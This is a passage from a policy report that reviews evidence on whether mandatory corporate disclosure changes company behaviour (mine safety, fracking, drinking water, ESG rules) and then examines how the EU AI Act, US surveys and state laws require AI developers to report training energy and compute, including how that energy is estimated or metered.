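If that is right, investors expected other people, rather than investors themselves, to put pressure on companies, and they expected shareholders to pay for it. Some shareholders may still have wanted the information, since share prices held up better at companies where pension funds and insurers owned a larger stake.

The estimate is a small difference over 15 trading days when there was also other news, including the Boston Marathon bombing and a major EU banking reform. Pairing companies within a country and sector should remove most of the effect of such news. The covered companies were also larger than their partners, but keeping only pairs with market values within 5 billion dollars of each other gave a similar result of −0.70%.

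Investors can react to a company's disclosures only if the information reaches them. *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* (Krueger, Sautner and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 17,680 companies in 65 countries between 2002 and 2020. After a country made ESG disclosure compulsory, bid-ask spreads fell by 8.4%, which suggests that traders had become more equally informed. This was about half the improvement that earlier research found when EU countries adopted international accounting standards.

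Trading conditions improved almost three times as much when a government issued the rule as when a stock exchange did, and about 50% more when companies could not avoid complying by explaining why. The NFRD came from governments but let companies explain why they had no policy.

Krueger and colleagues also found a smaller improvement among companies that had published sustainability reports before they had to, but researchers at Nyenrode found that spreads barely changed for companies that started reporting only under the NFRD. The NFRD may have been too loose to get useful information from reluctant companies. However, the Nyenrode comparison included only 77 companies, so chance could also explain the difference.

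A narrower spread shows that investors learned something, but not that they used it to put pressure on companies. A fund manager who learns that a steelmaker uses a lot of coal can sell the shares without asking the steelmaker to use less. A July 2021 draft by Krüger and colleagues reported that negative ESG incidents also became less likely under these rules. The version published in 2024 concentrates on share trading, so the earlier result is weak evidence about company behaviour.

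### Attention to records that were already public

When a company publishes a figure for the first time, outsiders get new information and the subject gets more attention. Most studies can measure only the combined effect:

effect of disclosure = effect of new information + effect of extra attention

A US rule on mine safety makes it possible to study the effect of attention separately from the effect of new information. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to include their safety records in their financial reports. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) explains that these records cover violations, citations and deaths, and that companies must make a separate filing when they receive certain serious safety orders. The government's mine safety agency was already publishing these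 records on its website, so the rule drew attention to them without making new information public.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners were registered with the SEC to mines whose owners were not. Both before and after the rule, anyone could look up the records of both groups on a website. If investors had already been reading them there, repeating the records in a financial report should have changed nothing.

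However, citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, according to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from Chicago Booth, the business school where most of the researchers worked. Mine operators report their own injuries, so worse record-keeping could explain some of the fall in injuries. The fall in citations is harder to dismiss because inspectors issue them and the researchers counted them per hour of inspection.

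Investors reacted more strongly to the filings than to the website. When a company reported an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach, in an SEC filing, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the website. The median share-price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse. *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets*, a preliminary case study, found no significant reaction, but it covered only one mining company and is little evidence against a much larger sample.

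Investors may not have caused all of the improvement. Chief executives have to certify their companies' financial reports, so some may have looked closely at their mines' safety records for the first time. The comparison between mines can't separate the effect of this internal attention from the effect of attention from outside the company.

Along with the improvement, coal output per unit of labour fell by 0.9% relative to mines outside the rule. The securities law commentator Karen Woody objects in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the rule imposes burdens like this on some mine owners and exempts others. The study covered 151 registered owners, and miners who work for unregistered owners get no protection from the rule.

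Glaeser and Guay (2017), in *Identification and generalizability in accounting research*, question how far the result applies to other information in SEC filings. Repeating a record can help only if its audience has overlooked the original. This also seems to have been true of the UK carbon rule, which repackaged public figures. A government database may therefore have little effect until someone publishes its contents where investors or journalists already look.

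### Officials, campaigners and local residents

In 2008, China began requiring companies in two share indices, one in Shanghai and one in Shenzhen, to report on corporate social responsibility. The rule didn't require them to spend anything on social or environmental projects. In *The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities*, Chen, Hung and Wang (2018) nevertheless found that covered companies became less profitable, and that industrial wastewater and sulphur dioxide emissions fell in the cities the rule affected most.

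*CSR When Companies Pay and Society Benefits* (2019), a summary from Mingyi Hung's university, HKUST, attributes the change to government watchdogs, non-governmental organisations and others, who could use the reports to put pressure on companies. The fall in profits fits that explanation, because profits should have risen if companies had merely found cheap ways to save energy or materials while preparing their reports.

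But the pollution figures cover whole cities, including factories the rule didn't apply to. China was also pursuing national sulphur dioxide targets in those years, and officials may have pushed hardest in the cities with the most large listed companies. The study is better evidence that reporting was costly for companies than that any particular group forced them to pollute less.

A later Chinese rule had a worse result. It required some companies to report on their poverty relief work in addition to their general ESG reporting. *The Externalities of Mandatory ESG Disclosure* (Jiang, Kang and colleagues) found that these companies spent more on poverty relief but also polluted more, especially if they were short of money or faced strong competition. A company with a limited budget may spend it on what it expects readers of its reports to check.

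The clearest evidence of public pressure comes from hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in the United States. Operators pump fluid into deep rock to release oil and gas, and large amounts of salty, toxic wastewater come to the surface as well. From about 2010, many states required operators to publish the location and operator of each newly fractured well and the chemicals used in it.

Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023), in *Internalizing Externalities*, studied 154,324 wells in 16 states and about 325,000 measurements of river and stream water from 2006 to 2019. They compared areas with fracking to nearby areas without it, before and after each state's rule took effect. They tracked the concentrations of four salts typical of fracking wastewater. These measurements don't depend on what companies report.

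Concentrations of four salts fell by 9% to 14%, although the fall in bromide was generally not significant. A version of the paper titled *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* gives a range of 9% to 17%. Water quality measures unrelated to fracking didn't improve in the same way, and salt levels didn't fall significantly in areas with only conventional drilling, so a general decline in industrial activity is an unlikely explanation.

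The timing also points to fracking. Salt levels usually jump between 91 and 180 days after drilling begins, when a new well produces a lot of wastewater. After the disclosure rules took effect, these jumps were 22% smaller. Operators had fewer wastewater spills and drilled slightly fewer wells, but existing wells produced as much as before. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from handling wastewater more carefully.

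Bonetti and colleagues also found that soon after the rules took effect, local newspapers published more about fracking's environmental effects, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers and residents held more protests. Water quality improved more in counties that had a local newspaper or environmental group, and in those where coverage and protests were more frequent. It also improved more where listed companies owned more of the wells, perhaps because they face more scrutiny than private ones.

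Counties with newspapers and active campaigners may differ in other ways, such as having wealthier residents or stricter local officials. Even so, few disclosure studies measure the pressure and the pollution separately, and in this one both changed in the same places. The pressure's success is also surprising, because salt in a river is hard to trace to a single operator.

The disclosure rules probably helped residents because the information was local. Someone worried about a stream could look up the wells nearby and find out who ran them. Reports under the CSRD rarely let residents look up nearby sites in this way.

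### Customers

The main evidence on pressure from customers comes from US drinking water. A 1996 law requires water utilities to give their customers an annual water quality report listing any violations of health standards. The first reports covered 1998. The smallest utilities only had to tell customers they could ask for a copy, medium-sized ones had to publish the report in a place such as a local newspaper, and those with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it.

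Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 Massachusetts utilities from 1990 to 2003. Those that had to mail their reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. Severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the analysis with national data for 1990 to 2001. Health violations fell by about 33%, and the improvement lasted for at least the four years they could observe. But how the reports reached customers made little consistent difference. If customers' reactions had driven the improvement, a mailed report should have worked better than one customers had to find in a newspaper or ask for.

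Customers have little power over a water utility anyway, because nearly all utilities are local monopolies. They could buy bottled water, but utilities sell very little water for drinking. About 70% of household water use is indoors, 20% of that comes from taps, and two thirds of tap water is cold:

0.70 × 0.20 × 0.67 ≈ 9%

People also wash their hands and cook with this water. If they drink a third of it, a utility whose customers all switched to drinking bottled water would lose only about 3% of its household sales.

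Customers could complain to the utility or to local politicians instead. Baker and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing utilities whose customers differed in income, race and political affiliation, and found no difference in how the utilities responded. They think utilities more likely learned from preparing the reports and improved their processes, though they had no data on those processes.

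One weakness of that explanation is that utilities already had to test their water and comply with federal standards before 1998, so the reports probably contained few measurements that were new to them. Managers may simply dislike having to publish a list of their utility's failures, whoever the customers are. Other parts of the 1996 law, which overhauled drinking water regulation, could also have contributed to the fall.

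Some of the reported improvement may not be real. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the national database. Earlier research in Massachusetts found that some utilities chose when or how often to take samples to avoid detecting a violation. Baker and colleagues could not check for this across more than 46,000 utilities, but they found no evidence that utilities were reducing bacteria by adding more disinfectant, which can create harmful by-products.

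### The conditions for disclosure to work

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), the public policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil described what must happen before disclosure changes a company's conduct. People must receive the information when they are making a decision, understand it, and be able to act on it. The company must then notice how people act and have a reason to respond.

A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets all of these conditions. Diners see the grade at the door, know that an A is better than a C and can eat next door instead, and the owner notices the lost customers. If the grade appeared only in a city database, few diners would see it before ordering, however accurate it was.

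The table applies the conditions to four of the rules.

| Rule | Where readers find the information | What they can do | What the company notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFRD | Annual reports, often scattered through the text | Sell shares or campaign | Questions from investors, bad publicity |
| US mine safety rule | Financial filings that investors already read | Sell shares | A lower share price |
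| US fracking rules | Public well records and local news | Protest, test the water, demand a ban | Protests and the threat of stricter laws |
| US drinking water reports | Newspapers, the post or the internet | Complain, but not change supplier | Complaints |

The fracking and mine safety rules meet the conditions best. The NFRD is weakest at the first step, because readers often struggled to find or compare the information. That difficulty may help explain why studies of the directive disagree so much.

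A more direct test is a California law that requires companies to disclose how they check their suppliers for human rights abuses. The accounting researcher Guoman She found that companies checked their suppliers more after the law and that the suppliers' human rights performance improved. The effects were stronger where campaigners and socially conscious shareholders put more pressure on companies, where customers had more reason to use the information, and where the law did more to make the information comparable. Fung, Graham and Weil would predict each of these differences.

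Drinking water fits these conditions less well, because utilities improved even though their customers could do little. The conditions describe how outsiders change a company's behaviour, but a company may also act because it compares itself with competitors, discovers a problem or expects criticism that never comes. An improvement after a disclosure rule therefore does not by itself show that outsiders used the information.

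### The case against mandated disclosure

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails. For it to work, legislators must choose the right information, companies must present it well, and people must read it, understand it and use it to make better decisions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think each of these steps is difficult and they rarely all succeed.

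They mostly blame the amount of disclosure. One disclosure may be too long to read, and even a short one competes for attention with all the others a person receives. A patient signing a consent form or a borrower taking out a mortgage often wants advice about what to do, but gets pages of facts instead. Simplifying the form helps only a little, because the decision is still complicated. Legislators keep adding disclosures because they cost the government little and few people object to giving the public more information.

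Much of the evidence supports this account of readers. The Transparency Policy Project notes that drinking water reports had improved little in scope, quality or use, and that in a 2011 report the GAO was less optimistic about them than Bennear and Olmstead had been. Even professional investors apparently overlooked mine safety records on a government website. Few members of the public are likely to read a full CSRD report.

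Disclosure can change how companies behave even if most people never read it. Under disclosure rules, fewer miners were hurt and less fracking wastewater reached rivers. A reporter can read a well record on behalf of a whole county, and a fund manager can read a safety filing on behalf of thousands of savers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mainly about individuals who face complicated choices alone, so their argument applies better to mortgage forms than to company reports with professional readers.

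These successes don't show that disclosure usually works either. Researchers tend to study rules with outcomes they can count, such as injuries or salt in a river, and a narrow rule about a measurable harm is probably more likely to succeed than a broad one. Journals may also be more willing to publish a clear effect than a null result. Nobody has a representative sample of disclosure laws, so nobody can calculate how often they fail.

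Ben-Shahar and Schneider also worry that disclosure lets legislators avoid more effective rules. The studies of mines, wells and water utilities don't test this, because they compare disclosure with no disclosure rather than with stricter rules. Fracking had long been exempt from parts of federal environmental law when states began to require disclosure. A direct limit on wastewater spills might have cut pollution by more than 14%, or the industry might have blocked it and left residents with no new protection.

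## What energy and compute reporting the law asks of AI developers

Outsiders can put pressure on a company only if they can see its figures, and they can rarely see how much energy a developer used to train an AI model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to record the energy and computing power used for each large model, but they have to show the record only to regulators who ask for it. The United States has no equivalent rule, though officials there are starting to collect electricity figures from data centres, which run many other jobs besides training.

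### The duty in the AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies in every member state without national laws to implement it. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation for each model and keep it up to date. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do a wide range of tasks. Its provider is the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name. American and Chinese developers have the same duty as European ones if they offer their models in the EU.

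*Annex XI* of the Act lists what the documentation must contain. Point 2(d) covers how long the training took and the computing resources it used, such as the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations like an addition or a multiplication. Point 2(e) covers the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A developer that doesn't know the energy figure may estimate it from the computing resources, so it can comply without measuring its electricity use.

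The wording doesn't specify whether a model's energy consumption includes failed training attempts or data centre cooling. If the chips used 100,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) and the cooling another 20,000, one developer might record 100,000 and another 120,000 for identical runs, and both could defend their figure. Developers also only have to provide documentation "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which gives those with smaller models a reason to write less.

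Article 53 allows the Commission to set common measurement methods through a delegated act, a type of secondary law. European standards bodies are also supposed to write standards for energy-efficient AI at the Commission's request. But the standards are not yet available and the detailed requirements are still undefined, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator. In 2026 the Commission worked on a study and a consultation about how to measure AI's energy use and whether to introduce a label. By August 2028 it must report on progress with the standards and consider whether binding measures are needed.

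### The computing threshold and the open-source exemption

Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must also document its tests and, where applicable, the architecture of the wider system, but none of these extra duties concerns energy.

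The threshold still affects energy reporting, because it limits an exemption for open-source models. A developer doesn't have to write the technical documentation if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the parameters and certain information about the model. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk. A developer that trains an open model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP therefore doesn't have to record the model's energy use, but one that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP does.

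Exempting smaller open models probably loses little information about total energy use, since the largest runs use the most. It loses more for anyone comparing training methods, because smaller developers may have the most efficient ones.

### What the Code of Practice requires

Most developers need more guidance than a phrase in an annex gives them, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides it in a questionnaire. Companies that sign the voluntary Code can use it to show that they comply with Article 53. Other companies have the same legal duty but must show compliance another way.

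Signatories must record the energy used for training in MWh, to at least two significant figures, and describe in about 100 words how they measured or estimated it. For inference, which means running the finished model to answer users' questions, they record only how much computation the model needs for a sample task of their choosing, such as generating 100,000 tokens (the fragments of words that language models process). They record computation rather than energy because the energy used for inference depends on the hardware and the data centre as well as the model.

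National regulators get some of the figures in less detail than the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

| Item on the form | AI Office | National regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used for training | MWh, two significant figures | The same |
| Computation used for training | FLOP, two significant figures | Order of magnitude, such as 10^24 |
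| Training time | Days elapsed, and days of use added up over all chips of each type | A range, such as one to three months |
| Computation for a sample inference task | FLOP, two significant figures | The same |

The form has one large exception, for developers that can't estimate the energy for lack of "critical information from a compute or hardware provider". They may enter "N/A" and state what kind of information is missing. Many developers rent their chips from a cloud company, which may not reveal how much electricity the chips used.

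The form's "N/A" exception is more lenient than it needs to be. Annex XI already lets developers estimate energy from computing resources, and the form also requires them to record the type of chip and the number of days of use. Anyone with that information can make a rough estimate from the chip's rated power. A developer should therefore almost always be able to estimate its energy use, and the AI Office could challenge an "N/A" on that ground. But the exception gives developers less reason to demand electricity figures from their cloud companies when they negotiate contracts.

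A company that modifies someone else's model has to document only the modification. This avoids counting the original training twice, but the records of a heavily modified model's total energy use may be split across several companies.

### Who sees the figures

Developers keep the form on file and hand over parts of it when the AI Office asks, rather than submitting it when they release a model. They keep earlier versions for ten years. National regulators must make their requests through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only what is strictly necessary for the regulator's work at that time. Recipients must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information.

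Companies that build products on a model receive other parts of the documentation, such as the accepted types of input, but not the items on energy or computation. A hospital choosing between two language models, or a software company that wants to build on one of them, can't use the AI Act to find out which took less energy to train. Signatories only have to "consider" publishing what they have documented.

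The AI Office will not automatically build up a record of the industry's energy use. To compare developers, or to follow one over several years, it would have to request the same items each time and show that it needed them. It could plausibly justify these requests as a way to check whether the documentation is complete. Justifying them on climate policy grounds would be harder, because a request must serve the AI Office's tasks under the Act.

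The duty to document has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to document older ones. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to comply and, in the last resort, restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher:

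maximum fine = max(0.03 × worldwide turnover, 15 million euros)

A developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could face a fine of up to 600 million euros, while the maximum for any company with a turnover below 500 million is 15 million. A company can be fined for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a request as well as for having no documentation. Italian fines under the NFRD were capped at 150,000 euros. The AI Act's penalties are much stronger, but its disclosures reach a much smaller audience. The Commission has not had the power to impose these fines for long enough to show whether it would use it over a missing energy figure.

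### What developers publish voluntarily

Few developers publish their energy figures voluntarily. For *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) checked the public documents for 39 models from 13 providers. They based their questions on the Code's form and scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. Three questions covered training time, training energy and the method of measuring energy.

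For 33 of the 39 models, the provider had published nothing about energy consumption, and for 31, nothing about how it measured consumption. On average, models earned 11.5% of the available points for computation and energy, compared with 97% for architecture and basic properties.

Models from companies that had signed the Code did worse than the others. They earned 5.6% of the points for computation and energy, against 16.7% for the rest. With three questions worth two points each, the percentages correspond to

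signatories: 6 of 108 points (18 models × 6)

others: 21 of 126 points (21 models × 6)

Signatories had a slightly higher average overall score than non-signatories, 27.6 out of 42 against 26.3. But Dalerci and colleagues gave 2 of those points for signing the Code itself. Without them, signatories would average 25.6, less than non-signatories.

These results suggest that a duty that lets companies keep their figures confidential has not led many of them to publish voluntarily. They don't show that signatories are breaking their commitments, because the Code allows this confidentiality. They also don't show that signing makes companies more secretive, because the two groups differ in other ways. The signatories in the sample (Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) sell access to many of their models, while the other group contained more developers that give their models away and publish technical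 details with them. Some of the models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, also came out before the Code existed.

Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so neither accepted the transparency rules. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed to comply with the AI Act, had the highest score in the benchmark, 38 out of 42. Its score shows that a developer can publish most of what the form covers, though the research project behind it has less to lose from doing so than a company with close competitors.

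### Whether the CSRD covers AI developers

CSRD reports are public, so they could disclose some energy figures. But AI developers can use a great deal of electricity with few staff, and the employee threshold in Omnibus I would exempt a small European developer even if it trained one of the world's largest models.

Most of the largest developers are American, so they come under the separate rule for foreign parents. Google, Microsoft and Meta comfortably pass its turnover test. The rule will also cover younger companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic if their European sales are large enough and they book enough of those sales through an EU subsidiary or branch. Until the first of these reports appear in 2029, a large Irish subsidiary may have to report for itself, but its figures would not include a training run its parent carried out in Texas.

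Even a complete report would not reveal the energy used for one training run. Take a technology company whose electricity use rises from 30 million to 36 million MWh in a year in which it spends 150,000 MWh on training a new model. The run makes up

share of total: 150,000 ÷ 36,000,000 ≈ 0.4%

share of the increase: 150,000 ÷ 6,000,000 = 2.5%

If the company had trained the model with 20% less energy, its total would have fallen by less than 0.1%. A reader couldn't distinguish that from a fall caused by a mild winter or a slow month for online advertising. The training run might also span two financial years.

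Renting chips makes a developer's energy total even less informative. The energy figure in a CSRD report covers a company's own operations, so a developer that rents all its chips could truthfully report little more than the electricity used in its offices. The training energy would appear in the cloud company's total, combined with that of thousands of other customers. The developer might include the resulting emissions in its Scope 3 figure, but this is the least reliable figure in most reports. A separate EU scheme collects energy figures from data centres, but by site rather than by model.

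### The American survey of data centres

The US government has approached the subject through the electricity grid. *Data Center Energy Impacts and State Responses* (Fitzpatrick, 2025) reports that US data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, up from 60 terawatt-hours in 2016. *Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026) argues that demand is growing faster than grid planners can track. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued its rarest level of alert because of data centres.

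The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, had already tried to survey one kind of data centre. In January 2024 it obtained emergency approval to make cryptocurrency miners report their electricity use. The emergency approval let it skip the usual public comment period. The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued in February, arguing that there was no emergency. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. The EIA then settled the case by withdrawing the survey and agreeing to destroy the answers it had received.

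The EIA has since been more cautious, launching three voluntary pilot studies in March 2026, in Texas, in Washington state, and in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies with data centres in those places and asked each to report on at least one site (EIA, 2026). The questions covered energy sources, electricity use, site characteristics, servers and cooling.

On 27 November 2026 the EIA proposed a national version, Form EIA-872. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the survey would cover every data centre whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 megawatt. A site running at 1 megawatt all year would use 8,760 MWh (24 × 365), far less than the largest training runs use, so the survey would cover practically any site where a company trains a large model.

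The EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year, at a total cost of $1,158,268, or about $830 and nine hours of work per response. That burden is far smaller than even the Commission's lowest estimate for an NFRD report.

The notice doesn't state whether companies would have to answer. TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* relays a report that the EIA told Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley it planned a mandatory national survey after the pilots. The EIA probably still plans to do this, but it reportedly told the senators months before the notice. If the survey is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide can skip it, and the national total will be too low.

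Even if the survey is mandatory, the public will see only aggregate statistics, because a federal confidentiality law protects each site's answers. Grid planners could check their forecasts against the totals, but residents couldn't look up a nearby data centre. The form also collects figures by site, and a site may train several models while serving users, so the figures may not show how much energy went into training any one model. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the EIA hopes to run the survey that year. It has followed the ordinary procedure this time, which avoids the objection that ended the survey of miners.

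### What Congress passed and what it didn't

A second source of figures is a law that Congress passed a few days after the EIA's proposal. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act mainly speeds up permits for energy projects and makes data centres pay for their grid connections. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) reports that the House approved it on 1 December 2026 and President Trump signed it two days later.

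The law will also require utilities to report separately how much electricity they sell to data centres, according to a fact sheet by Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the law's sponsors, which Edwards (2026) describes in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 adds in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) that the EIA must change Form 861 to collect these figures. Utilities already use the form to report their annual sales to households, businesses and industry.

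This clause could reveal more than the new survey. The EIA publishes Form 861 figures for each utility, and if it does the same for data centres, the figure for a small utility with one very large customer would in effect disclose that customer's electricity use. The data would come from the seller's meters, so a developer couldn't improve its figure by choosing a convenient method. But most large data centres are in places such as Northern Virginia, where one utility serves many of them, and its total wouldn't show how much each one uses.

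Two other bills would go further. The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in October 2026, would require the EIA to collect and publish data on who owns data centres and how much energy and water they use (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). Companies that failed to report or gave misleading information could face fines of up to $1 million a day. A bill by Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*).

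Both are only proposals. Vindman's proposal is the closest of the American measures to the fracking rules, which let residents look up the wells near them, but it would not separate training from other work in the same building.

### Reporting on computing power in the US

For a little over a year, the US had a federal reporting duty for individual training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report very large computing clusters and models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The reports went only to the government and were to cover matters such as security and safety test results. The order didn't require energy figures, but officials could have estimated energy use from the size of the clusters.

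In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty.

Some states have since passed laws for the largest models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar. Neither law requires developers to publish the energy used for training or the exact amount of computation, so readers learn at most that a model passed the threshold.

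An older California law, SB 253 of 2023, may produce more information about energy, although it is not about AI. It requires companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, with Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting starting in 2026 and Scope 3 in 2027. It has no employee threshold, so it can cover a developer with too few employees for the CSRD. But a developer that buys renewable electricity can report low emissions from a training run of any size, and one that rents its chips can leave the run out of its Scope 1 and Scope 2 figures.

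## How the energy of a training run is calculated

A developer can meter the equipment that trains a model or estimate the energy from the amount of computation, and the AI Act accepts either. Both methods require deciding which equipment and which work to count, so figures calculated honestly for the same model can differ severalfold.

### Estimating energy from computation

The estimate starts from training compute, the number of FLOP needed to train the model:

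energy = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation) × power per chip × PUE

Peak chip speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, which is well below 100% because chips often wait for data. Power per chip includes a share of the power used by the rest of the server, such as its memory and fans. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add 20% to the energy used by the computing equipment.

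Take a model that needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP, trained on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, a utilisation of 40% and a power of 1.3 kW each, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2:

5 × 10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours

34.7 million × 1.3 kW × 1.2 ≈ 54 million kWh = 54 GWh

A cluster of 20,000 chips would take about 72 days to do this.

Outsiders rarely know the utilisation. At 30% the same run would use 72 GWh, and at 50% it would use 43 GWh. The real difference would be somewhat smaller, because a busier chip draws more power and this calculation holds power constant.

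The 1.3 kW figure is close to the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, or 1.28 kW per chip. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez et al., 2025) compared this rating with metered power during training at a US national laboratory and a cloud company. Even demanding jobs drew on average no more than 76% of the rating, or about 0.97 kW per chip. Estimates based on rated power were wrong by 27% to 37%.

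Some estimates leave out the power used by the rest of the server. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), for example, uses the H100's 700-watt rating and adds only cooling. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026) assumes an average of 600 watts per chip and adds 30% for the rest of the server. The total of 780 watts per chip is still less than Newkirk and colleagues measured for the most demanding jobs.

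PUE also varies widely. The supercomputing centre in the last example has a PUE of 1.08, whereas the worldwide average in 2023 was 1.58 (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024, *AI, Climate, and Regulation*). The table shows the worked case with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | Energy |
|---|---|
| Worked case | 54 GWh |
| Utilisation of 30% | 72 GWh |
| Utilisation of 50% | 43 GWh |
| 0.97 kW per chip (metered servers) | 40 GWh |
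| 0.7 kW per chip (rating of the chip alone) | 29 GWh |
| PUE of 1.58 | 71 GWh |
| PUE of 1.08 | 49 GWh |

Combining the lowest assumptions gives 21 GWh, and combining the highest gives 95 GWh. The training compute is the same in both.

### Where to put the meter

Using a meter removes the need to estimate utilisation or power draw, but the reading depends on where the meter is. Ebert and colleagues compare three levels of measurement.

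Many chips have built-in power sensors that are easy to read, but these leave out most of the server, so a total based on them is much too low. Software trackers can also give low readings. *The Costs of Reproducibility in Music Separation Research* (2026) reports that codecarbon, a common tracker, tends to underestimate energy use, and that a calculation from hardware specifications comes closer to power meter readings.

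A meter on each server's power supply measures the energy used by everything inside the server. Ebert and colleagues recommend measuring at this level because the reading depends on the model and the software rather than on the building's cooling. The developer can then report the data centre's PUE separately, although a PUE is only as accurate as the data centre's own returns. Server meters may miss the network equipment that connects the servers. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) adds 10% for this equipment in its model of the energy needed to answer users' questions.

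A meter for the whole data centre counts the energy used by the network and cooling, but its reading equals the energy of a training run only if no other work is running there at the time.

Many operators can already meter at the middle level. In a 2023 industry survey cited by Ebert and colleagues, 66% of data centres could track power at least for each rack, a cabinet that holds several servers, and about a third could track it for individual servers. But developers that rent chips may not get these readings. Germany requires data centres to tell customers each year how much energy is attributable to them, and Ebert and colleagues suggest this as a model for other countries.

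They also suspect that large developers already meter their power, since it is a major cost, but may prefer to report estimates to protect sensitive information. They would allow estimates only where no measurement exists, and would normally base them on the manufacturer's stated maximum power. Newkirk and colleagues' results suggest that this would overstate the servers' energy use by about a third (1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.32). The overestimate would be useful as an incentive to measure, because a developer could lower its reported figure just by installing meters.

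Estimates can also fail to show electricity savings, which is a drawback if reporting is meant to encourage them. If a developer lowers its chips' power limit and uses 10% less electricity, a meter will show the saving, but an estimate based on rated power could rise because the run might need more chip-hours.

### Deciding what belongs to the run

The Swiss Apertus models show how much depends on what developers count. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training the larger of the first two models took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures, downtime and the time spent loading the model. At the 560 watts the developers assumed for each chip and its attached processor, that makes 3.4 GWh. They published a figure of 5 GWh instead, based on how long they thought the run would realistically take with overheads:

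4,096 chips × 90 days × 24 hours × 0.56 kW ≈ 5 GWh

Neither figure includes cooling.

The next version started from the existing models and trained them further. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the logged training runs used 1.1 GWh. That figure excludes post-training (the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems), evaluation, smaller test runs and idle time on reserved chips. The whole project was allocated 9 million chip-hours, which the developers convert to about 5 GWh. Including the 5 GWh used to train the earlier models brings the total to about 10 GWh. All three figures are defensible, and the largest is about nine times the smallest.

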